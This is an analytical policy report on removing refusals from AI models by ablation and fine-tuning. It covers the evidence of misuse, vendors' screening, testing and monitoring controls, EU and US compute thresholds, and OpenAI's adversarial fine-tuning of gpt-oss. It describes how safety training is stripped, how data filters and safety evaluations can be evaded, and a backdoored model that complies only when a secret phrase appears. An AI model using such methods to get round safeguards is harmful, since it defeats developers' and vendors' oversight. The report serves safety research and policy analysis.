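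Restricting access to new uploads has limits too. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes ablated versions of ten models made for research and reports that other people had already published refusal-removed versions of nine. To download the paper's version of the tenth, users have to log in and share their contact details. That creates a record of who has the weights, but approval is automatic, so it doesn't keep anyone out.

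### Use and documented harm

The number of available models does not measure how often people use them to cause harm. People run these models on their own machines, where neither the original developer nor the hosting platform can see the requests. The public evidence of use comes mainly from the software people build around the models and what they say online.

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. They classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Lin and colleagues had earlier reviewed 229 such projects by hand and classified only 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies defined malice differently, and 10a Labs again relied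 on an automated classifier, so the higher share doesn't show that misuse has grown.

Most of the GitHub projects also seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), an average of seven each. New projects became more frequent from mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs connect the increase to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run compressed models at home, and 43% of the projects mention Ollama in their documentation. Convenient packaging may therefore have increased the use of these models more than newer ways of removing refusals did.

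Commercial services leave clearer traces. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored open models, 37 of which offered sexual role-play. One site, with more than 14,000 active users, reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The operator banned these prompts and had begun to remove them, but users evaded the ban. This is among the best-documented cases of harmful use. The researchers found only 32 listings involving uncensored models across three underground forums.

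Evidence about violence and fraud is more anecdotal. The NPR story describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan research for an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone interested in scam calls. Neither account shows that the model gave accurate help or that a crime followed. Private use is almost invisible, so the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that harm is rare.

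### Legitimate uses

Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Questions about medicine, computer security and crime can resemble harmful requests. Lin and colleagues counted 390 uncensored models whose descriptions mentioned medical advice or anatomy. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann objects more broadly to a few companies deciding which answers are acceptable.

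In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This required submitting real attack commands, and the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

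This is a strong example of the value of open weights but a weaker argument for removing refusals. Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not an ablated version, did the work with whatever safety training it had. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Some defenders may need a model that will do more than the original release. SC Media reported on Abliteration.ai, which sells access to modified open models, including GLM-5.3, for security testing that other models refuse to help with. Its co-founder argues that defenders must reproduce what attackers do, while critics warn that the service could also help attackers. Because the company runs the models on its own servers, it could at least check who its customers are and what they ask.

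## Fine-tuning services and what their vendors can control

A vendor that fine-tunes a model for a customer and keeps the weights can test the result, monitor its use and stop serving it. It can do this with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, though LoRA makes the service much cheaper to run. Most of this control ends if the customer can download a model that works without the vendor.

### Services and methods in late 2026

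OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones in January 2027. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists supervised fine-tuning and preference training for GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, image training for GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning for o4-mini, a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and the smallest version of GPT-4.1.

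OpenAI does not disclose in its guides whether it uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide mentions saving a "full model checkpoint" after each pass through the data, but that could describe either a LoRA model or a fully fine-tuned one. The customer calls the finished model by its ID through OpenAI's servers.

Microsoft is more open about its method, and says in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to its Foundry platform, that it uses LoRA. Foundry offers several of the same OpenAI models, with GPT-5 in a private preview. Microsoft's use of LoRA on GPT-4.1 doesn't show that OpenAI fine-tunes that model the same way. Foundry also offers four open models: Mistral's Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

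The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, listed the models that Google and Amazon customers could tune in November 2025. Google offered five Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock. The entries omit the tuning method for both services. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that both companies still offered managed fine-tuning in May 2026.

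| Service | Models customers can tune | Method | Access to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, o4-mini (existing customers only, some until October 2026) | Not disclosed in its guides | Through OpenAI's servers |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5 (private preview), four open models | LoRA | Deployment on Azure |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Not given in the institute's entry | Through Google's servers |
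| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Not given in the institute's entry | Through Amazon's servers |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, including large Qwen models | LoRA | Export not covered in the *LoRA Primer* |

Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions of a tuned model between Azure subscriptions, but these copies stay within its platform.

Most closed models offered for fine-tuning are old. OpenAI recommends a model from its GPT-6 generation to customers who are losing GPT-4.1, and the Future of Life Institute describes Claude 3 Haiku as one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. This limits the harm a customer could do by removing refusals, because the customer gets an older model rather than the vendor's best one.

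### Why LoRA suits a vendor

With LoRA, many customers can share one copy of the original model. For each request, the server computes the shared part of a layer's output and adds the correction from that customer's adapter:

output = Wx + (α/r)Bᵢ(Aᵢx)

Here W is the shared weight matrix, x is the layer's input, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are customer i's adapter matrices. If W is 8,192 × 8,192, computing Wx takes about 67 million multiplications. At rank 32, Tinker's default, the adapter adds about 0.5 million, or 0.8%.

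If 100 customers each want their own version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a vendor using full fine-tuning has to store 100 models of 140 GB each, or 14,000 GB. With rank-32 adapters on all the large matrices, it stores one 140 GB model and about 83 GB of adapters. Keeping every version loaded would take at least 200 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each for full fine-tuning and at least three for adapters, not counting the memory that conversations use.

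LoRA reduces the memory needed for training in the same way. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes how Tinker uses LoRA to share GPU memory between training runs. At the usual 16 bytes per trained weight, each extra rank-32 run on the same Llama model needs about 6.6 GB, compared with 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning, plus activations in both cases.

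The vendor gives up little quality on typical jobs by using LoRA. As a very rough guide, Thinking Machines advise having at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. The rank-32 adapter in this example has about 414 million parameters, enough by that guideline for a million answers averaging 400 tokens. Large batches can reduce LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, and raising the rank doesn't fix this.

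Sharing the original model also lets a vendor run some safety checks with fewer computing resources. The vendor can run a suspicious request with the adapter switched off and compare the two responses without loading another model. It can remove one customer's adapter without interrupting anyone else. A vendor with fully fine-tuned models could do both, but it would need a separate copy of the whole model for each customer.

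### Checking accounts and training data

First, vendors can control who trains a model. Within a customer's organisation, ordinary Microsoft Foundry users may train models, but deploying one requires an owner's role or a custom role with the same permission. This can stop an employee from putting an untested model into use, but not an organisation whose owners intend to misuse the model. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, which is a stronger barrier because someone it has banned can't simply open a new organisation and start a training job.

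The vendor can also screen the training data. Microsoft's 2025 documentation states that a training job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. The customer isn't charged for the failed job and receives a list of the categories that caused it, such as violence or self-harm. The list helps customers correct honest mistakes, but it also shows dishonest customers what the filter detected.

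OpenAI rejects training files that it considers unsafe. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its customer forum, one customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean data without explaining why, and another objected that it could accept a dataset and then block it a month later. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these claims without seeing the data. False alarms are still a drawback of strict screening, especially in medicine and computer security.

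Researchers have defeated data screening in experiments, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) recounts.

The design of a vendor's service can also make screening harder. Tinker gives customers low-level functions for running each training step, so they can design their own training procedures. A vendor that receives data in batches during training may be unable to inspect the whole dataset beforehand. It could still check each batch, but a harmful pattern spread across many batches would be harder to detect.

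Requiring a minimum number of training examples offers little protection. OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten, and ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Microsoft says that so few examples won't noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true of many ordinary tasks.

### Limiting the update

A vendor chooses which parts of the model a training job can change. Microsoft lets customers set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier for the learning rate, but its list of settings does not include the LoRA rank. Microsoft could therefore impose a low rank on all customers, although this would probably do little for safety. Rank-1 LoRA was enough to teach refusals in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, and removing refusals may not require a higher rank.

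Restrictions designed for safety are more promising than a low LoRA rank alone. For example, a vendor could apply Safe LoRA or SaLoRA, or mix safety training into the customer's fine-tuning job. But such measures constrain every customer, including those whose harmless tasks need changes that the measures block.

### Testing the tuned model before deployment

After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model for 13 categories of unsafe output, including violence, hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many responses fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model's deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed.

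OpenAI's safety test checks a fine-tuned model's responses rather than its weights, so it works equally well with LoRA and full fine-tuning. It can catch a model that lost its refusals by accident as well as one that a customer changed on purpose. OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds, so a customer can't tell how many unsafe responses a model may give and still pass. None of the 13 categories is specifically for biological weapons or hacking, so tests of those subjects would have to come under a broader category, such as illegal acts.

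Microsoft also tests each tuned model, including unfinished ones. If a customer pauses the training of an OpenAI model, the paused version becomes available for deployment only after the safety evaluation. Otherwise, a customer could pause a job just before the end and use the model untested.

These tests can pass an unsafe model, such as the GPT-3.5 model that Qi and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a secret phrase. They can also fail a safe model by chance. A safe model with a 1% chance of failing each of 13 independent tests would fail at least one of them about 12% of the time. A vendor can reduce this risk by using more test requests or looser thresholds, but looser thresholds let more unsafe models through.

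In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had previously produced a passing model. The new model failed, even though the settings and random seed were the same. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. This suggests a fault in OpenAI's system, but one customer's account doesn't show how often it happened.

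Some inconsistency may come from the training itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 saved versions of two models trained on two datasets to see whether safety scores stay similar when a model's responses vary at random, and across random seeds and training lengths. As the title indicates, fine-tuning made the evaluations less consistent. A vendor that tests only once could therefore approve one version of a model and reject another that differs only in its random seed.

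### Monitoring use and withdrawing a model

A hosted model can pass every test and still show a problem once someone uses it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says that the company continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored their use. OpenAI's more recent *Safety checks* confirms that its checks cover all fine-tuned models. An entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

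OpenAI also describes smaller steps. If it suspects one of a customer's users, it can hold back the model's response until extra checks finish. If the response fails them, the user sees none of it, whereas ordinary monitoring might detect a dangerous answer only after the user has read it. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it can block that user from a model.

OpenAI identifies users by a label that the customer's software sends with each request. Blocking one user therefore works best when the customer cooperates, and OpenAI asks customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. If the customer is the one misusing the service, OpenAI has to act against the whole organisation. OpenAI says it may currently block individuals over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so blocking individuals may do less about fraud or harassment.

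These descriptions don't show how well the controls work. A vendor can count the users it blocks but not the misuse it fails to notice. Some harmful requests look innocent individually, so a vendor may need to examine a customer's activity over days or weeks to detect them. Closer monitoring leaves honest customers with less privacy.

Withdrawing a tuned model is simpler, because the vendor can stop serving it, delete the adapter or close the account, and the customer has no working copy left. Microsoft already removes a tuned model's deployment after 15 days without use, although it keeps the model so the customer can deploy it again. It does this as routine housekeeping, but it could use the same ability to respond quickly to misuse.

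### What changes when the customer can download the model

If a customer can download a working model, the vendor can apply controls only before the download.

| Control | Vendor keeps the weights | Customer downloads a working model |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | At sign-up and later | Before the download only |
| Data screening | For every training job | For jobs on the vendor's service, but the customer can train again elsewhere |
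| Limits on the update | For every training job | As above |
| Safety tests | Before deployment and later | Before the download only |
| Monitoring of use | For as long as the customer uses the model | None |
| Withdrawal | At any time | Only of copies on the vendor's service |

A vendor that fully fine-tunes a closed model and lets the customer download the result gives away the whole model. With LoRA, the vendor could keep control of the model by handing over only the adapter, which is of little use without the closed original. LoRA offers no such protection if the original is open, because the customer can download it and combine it with the adapter.

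Open models would be vulnerable even if the vendor never exported an adapter, because a customer can train a copy elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 review of eight AI companies found that all but Anthropic had released the weights of at least one model. It recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of these models. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released their frontier models, while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released only non-frontier models.

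The institute recorded that Google's and Anthropic's hosted tuning had safety measures, but its entries gave no details. For OpenAI's service, it listed only the models. OpenAI describes several safeguards of its own, so the omission isn't evidence that it lacked them.

### Contract terms for released weights

A company can also forbid misuse of weights it no longer controls. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, covers weights the company makes available and modified versions of them. It bans uses such as developing weapons with mass-casualty potential, writing malicious code and defrauding people. It also makes anyone who offers the models to others responsible for those users' compliance.

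A clause on safeguards forbids users to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials" in order to do something else the policy prohibits. On the most natural reading, removing refusals breaks this clause only if the person does it for a prohibited purpose. A researcher would then be allowed to study the removal of safety training, but a fraudster would not be allowed to use the same technique. The clause does not distinguish between LoRA, full fine-tuning and directional ablation.

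If someone uses these models through Tinker, the service's terms also apply, but the model policy takes priority where the two conflict over how the models may be used. The company can enforce its rules on Tinker by refusing service. Once someone runs the weights on their own machine, the company has to discover a violation and identify the person responsible before it can act. Contract terms may still deter businesses, which have reputations and assets to protect, but they are unlikely to stop an anonymous user.

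### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI announced the end of its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026. OpenAI set out three stages:

- **May 7, 2026:** Organisations that had never used fine-tuning could no longer start a job.
- **July 2, 2026:** Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access to training.
- **January 6, 2027:** The remaining customers can start new jobs until this date.

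Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the original models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions retire on January 14, 2027, so a customer who tuned one of them on the last day OpenAI allows it would have about a week to use it.

OpenAI's public notice gives no reason for closing the service. Sawers quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that its newer models follow instructions and formats better, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning because prompting has become cheaper and faster. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer who quoted part of the same announcement suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money, and neither explanation mentions safety.

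Two details in OpenAI's notice are weak evidence to the contrary. OpenAI opens the page by saying that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but this describes all its retirements. It also gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although it normally promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It doesn't say that this exception applied, and it gave similarly short notice for some text-to-speech models.

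The closure will reduce opportunities for harmful fine-tuning on OpenAI's own service, but it will not end hosted tuning of OpenAI's models. In a June 2026 schedule, Microsoft said it would accept training jobs for GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027 and serve the tuned models until October 14. It had also extended tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers. Microsoft's Azure service uses LoRA, while OpenAI has not disclosed its method. On both services, the vendor screens the data, tests the model and holds the weights.

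Other customers may move to open models, which they can train with LoRA on rented hardware. Sawers notes that the closure doesn't affect this option. If many do, the closure could shift some fine-tuning from a service with safety tests to places without them. The announcement contains no figures on how many customers are likely to take either route.

### Is a tunable closed model close to an open one?

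*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, argues that closed models with a tuning service are "much closer" to open ones in risk. The researchers who ran the GPT-3.5 experiments wrote it, relying mainly on those results. They concluded that breaking a closed model's safeguards was as easy and affordable as breaking an open one's, and that policy should focus more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks than on whether a model is open or closed.

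The brief is convincing on how easily a customer could remove a model's refusals in 2023. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed more refusals from GPT-3.5 than from the open Llama 2 model. Altering a closed model can also be more dangerous if it is more capable than any model available for download. Even a careful vendor can fail to prevent this, since an attacker needs to find only one dataset that the vendor's filters and tests miss.

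Risk also depends on what the attacker can do after training. Someone with an altered open model can use it in private, copy it and publish it, and people have uploaded thousands of such models to Hugging Face. If the model is hosted, the attacker has to send every request to the vendor, under an account that the vendor can investigate and close. They can resell access or publish the model's answers, but they can't give anyone else the model. The vendor can also retest every tuned model it serves if it discovers a new form of abuse.

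The strength of this reply depends on the kind of misuse. A fraud operation might need thousands of responses over several months, which gives the vendor many chances to notice it. Someone seeking one piece of dangerous information might need only a few. If monitoring misses those, closing the account afterwards does not take the information back. Against the second kind of misuse, the vendor's tests before deployment and its ability to hold back a suspicious response matter more than withdrawal.

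In November 2025, vendors mostly let customers tune older or smaller closed models, while Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their frontier models. Someone who wants a capable model without refusals therefore has less reason to risk detection by attacking a hosted tuning service. This makes hosted services a less important source of harm, but that would change if a vendor let customers tune its best closed model.

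Stanford HAI's advice to focus on how people use models is also much easier to follow when a vendor can see that use. A regulator could ask the vendor of a hosted model for records of suspicious activity, but such records may not exist for a downloaded model. So the brief was right that keeping weights private does not protect refusals, but its comparison understated how much a vendor can still do after the refusals are gone.

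OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the date when all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 would stop working, including any that still answered harmful requests, but nobody can set such a date for the altered copies of Llama 2.

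## Rules and risk assessments for modified models

European rules for general-purpose AI models almost never apply to someone who removes a model's refusals, whether with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Responsibility depends mainly on how much computation the modification took, and removing refusals takes very little. Most of the duties stay with the original developer, who can prepare by testing what the model could do after someone else retrains it. OpenAI ran such a test on its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025.

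### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under their own name. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them adversarially and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

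The Act does not settle who is responsible after someone else fine-tunes a model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for this is

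C_modification > C_original / 3

where C is the computation used for training. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

The European Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that it expects those who modify models to become providers under the EU's AI Act "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

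The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, seems to have left the threshold unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the package, lists delays to other duties and a new prohibition but no change for those who modify models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

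### A worked example with Llama-3.1-8B

A common approximation for the computation in full training is 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 8-billion-parameter version took about

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose someone trains the model for three passes on 1,350 harmful examples, the number in the TamperBench experiments. If the examples average 200 tokens each, that comes to 810,000 tokens. LoRA needs about two thirds as much computation per token as full fine-tuning.

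| Modification | Computation (FLOP) | How many times larger the threshold is |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one run | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6 million |
| LoRA, one run | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 9 million |
| LoRA, 40 runs | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 230,000 |

To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens with full fine-tuning or 7.5 trillion with LoRA. Model size doesn't affect these figures, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. Modifiers who can't estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still over a million times the compute used in the single LoRA run.

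The guidelines' annex on counting computation changes little here. The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of its precision, so storing the frozen model in 4 bits doesn't reduce the count. Modifiers don't have to count failed experiments that they only learned from, which would exclude most of the 40 runs. Directional ablation involves no training.

### Who is responsible below the threshold

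Computation is only an indicator of whether the model has changed significantly. Removing refusals could greatly change a powerful model's systemic risk, so a regulator could in principle treat the person who did it as a provider. This is unlikely, because the Commission's FAQ describes meeting the threshold as the specific case in which a modifier takes on a provider's duties.

The Commission justifies placing systemic-risk duties on large-scale modifiers partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such modifications will change the risk. But developers have known since 2023 that a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can remove refusals. If foreseeability is the test, the provider of an open model with systemic risk ought to include that possibility in its own risk assessment, which it must keep up to date for as long as the model is on the market.

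Smaller open models fall outside that duty. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the Act presumes systemic risk, and an open-source model without systemic risk is also exempt from most of the documentation rules. Its provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, neither of which concerns refusals. If a hobbyist removes the model's refusals and publishes the result, these rules probably don't require anyone to restore them. The hobbyist may not even count as a provider, because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free. The platform that hosts the upload doesn't become the provider either.

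Other law may still apply. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, examine liability for modified models as well as duties under the AI Act. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits placing AI systems on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent them from creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads this as covering general-purpose generators as well as products made to create such material. The ban has no compute threshold, so it could apply to a company that removes an image model's safeguards with a small adapter and sells access to the model. But it covers only images, video and audio, and most models with their refusals removed generate text.

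When a vendor runs the fine-tuning, the Commission decides case by case whether the vendor or the customer has modified the model. An important factor is who controls the weights. A vendor that never hands them over could therefore remain responsible for the tuned model as a version of its own model, whichever tuning method it used.

Regulators could measure the change in a model's behaviour instead of the computation used to modify it. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss both approaches in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre. The first compares a model's abilities or individual answers before and after modification, and the second uses indirect measures such as the amount of computation or data. Comparing answers to harmful requests would detect the removal of refusals by LoRA, full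 fine-tuning or ablation. A modifier can estimate computation in advance, but a behavioural test would be harder to administer because it needs an agreed set of requests and a reliable judge, and automated judges disagree widely. Such a test would also make thousands of hobbyists potential providers, many of them anonymous or outside the EU.

### State and federal responses in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, has an even higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. The total includes later fine-tuning by the developer, and a developer that substantially modifies its own frontier model must publish a new transparency report. But a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or planning to use, that much computing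 power. Someone who downloads a frontier model would not qualify by training a LoRA adapter for it or by fully fine-tuning it on the same data.

In late April 2026, NCITE, the counter-terrorism research consortium, demonstrated ablated models to members of the House of Representatives, WXXI News reports. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easy such software was to get and that it might be used to build weapons of mass destruction. A compute threshold would not cover the models he saw, because ablating a model takes almost no computation.

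### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers usually assess an open model by counting how often the released version refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will modify the released version. At OpenAI, they trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

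They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while scores on tests of general ability stayed the same. They then trained the model further on biology tasks, where it could use a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges, where it could use a command line and a browser.

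Wallace and colleagues judged danger against OpenAI's "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below "High", so Wallace and colleagues used o3 for comparison, with its refusals removed for the biology tests.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but its lead over DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 was often small or within the margin of error. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

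The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, and the model's score on harder, professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, gpt-oss and o3 both failed every task unless given hints. Training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several next steps each added at most four percentage points.

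OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance the frontier. These results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### How far the results can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss for harm but did not retrain the open DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models they compared it with, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. Other weaknesses led the test to understate the danger. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the hacking challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with better data could have made the model more dangerous.

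Most of the biology tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as troubleshooting an ordinary experiment. A high score on these doesn't prove a novice could make a weapon, and a low score is only partly reassuring. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, although it consulted outside groups, including SecureBio and the AI evaluation organisation METR.

The comparison with o3 is also out of date. o3 was a strong model in early 2025, but OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology before gpt-oss came out. Showing that an open model released in late 2026 is weaker than o3 would provide little evidence about its risk.

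### Removing refusals and raising capability

The test shows why an assessment should treat a model's refusals and its knowledge separately. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of that knowledge must already have been in the model, hidden by its refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser.

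In cybersecurity, the original gpt-oss never refused the test tasks, so removing its refusals could not improve its results. It failed because it managed time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches, and the extra training did not fix these problems. Refusal rates would have been a poor guide to the risk in both fields, because refusals in biology hid what gpt-oss could do, and it failed the cybersecurity tasks without refusing any of them.

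EU law might also treat the two kinds of training differently. An expensive attempt to raise a model's capability could make someone a provider, while a cheap LoRA run that removed every refusal would not. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives 2.1 million GPU-hours for training the 120-billion-parameter model. At $2 per GPU-hour, a third of that would cost $1.4 million, which the attacker in OpenAI's test could perhaps afford. This comparison is rough because the Commission counts operations, not hours.

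### Whether a LoRA-only test would be enough

A test that used only LoRA would probably understate the risk of refusal removal only slightly. TamperBench found almost no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning after a search for good settings. For the same money, a developer could try far more datasets and settings with LoRA, and this wider search may reveal more than a few runs of full fine-tuning would.

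LoRA is less certain to match full fine-tuning at raising capability. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning for this, and in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at reinforcement learning even at rank 1. LoRA is therefore a reasonable substitute for some of OpenAI's test, though nobody has shown that the result holds for biology tasks with a browser. LoRA is more likely to fall short at teaching a model a large amount of new knowledge.

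Missing knowledge mattered for gpt-oss because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the filtered documents, and they accept that doing so might have raised the model's capability further. But they found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction, so the missing material may not have limited its performance much. A developer that relies on filtering should test full fine-tuning on the missing subject, or at least high-rank LoRA.

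A LoRA-only test could still miss a great deal if it measured only refusals. In OpenAI's test, the attackers had a browser, specialist data and rewards for correct answers, and these probably matter more than whether training changes every weight.

### The argument over open weights

The EU's AI Act already reflects part of the case for open weights. The Commission says the Act has exemptions for open-source models because they contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and because public weights bring transparency. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the ablation program Heretic, made a political argument to NPR, saying that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Limits in one country would also not bind developers in another. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is closing its gap in AI capability with the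 United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Supporters of limits point out that nobody can recall or monitor a downloaded model, even if the Commission orders its provider to withdraw it from the market. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, puts open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open model that nobody can monitor.

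Tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, partly support each position. The group tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Open and closed models got similar scores, so developers of open models are not necessarily worse at safety training. But every ablated model failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after ablation. The tests measured whether a model gave an answer, not whether anyone could act on it. The group found no evidence of terrorists using these models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

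Much of the disagreement is about what a new release should be compared with. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it gave considerable weight to the argument that if an equally capable open model already exists, one more adds little risk, and withholding it would sacrifice real benefits for almost no protection. But if each developer measures only the difference from the last release, ten releases that each raise scores on a test of dangerous knowledge by two points will raise them by 20 in total, without anyone having decided whether that total is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. For an open model, that level must be measured after its refusals have been removed.
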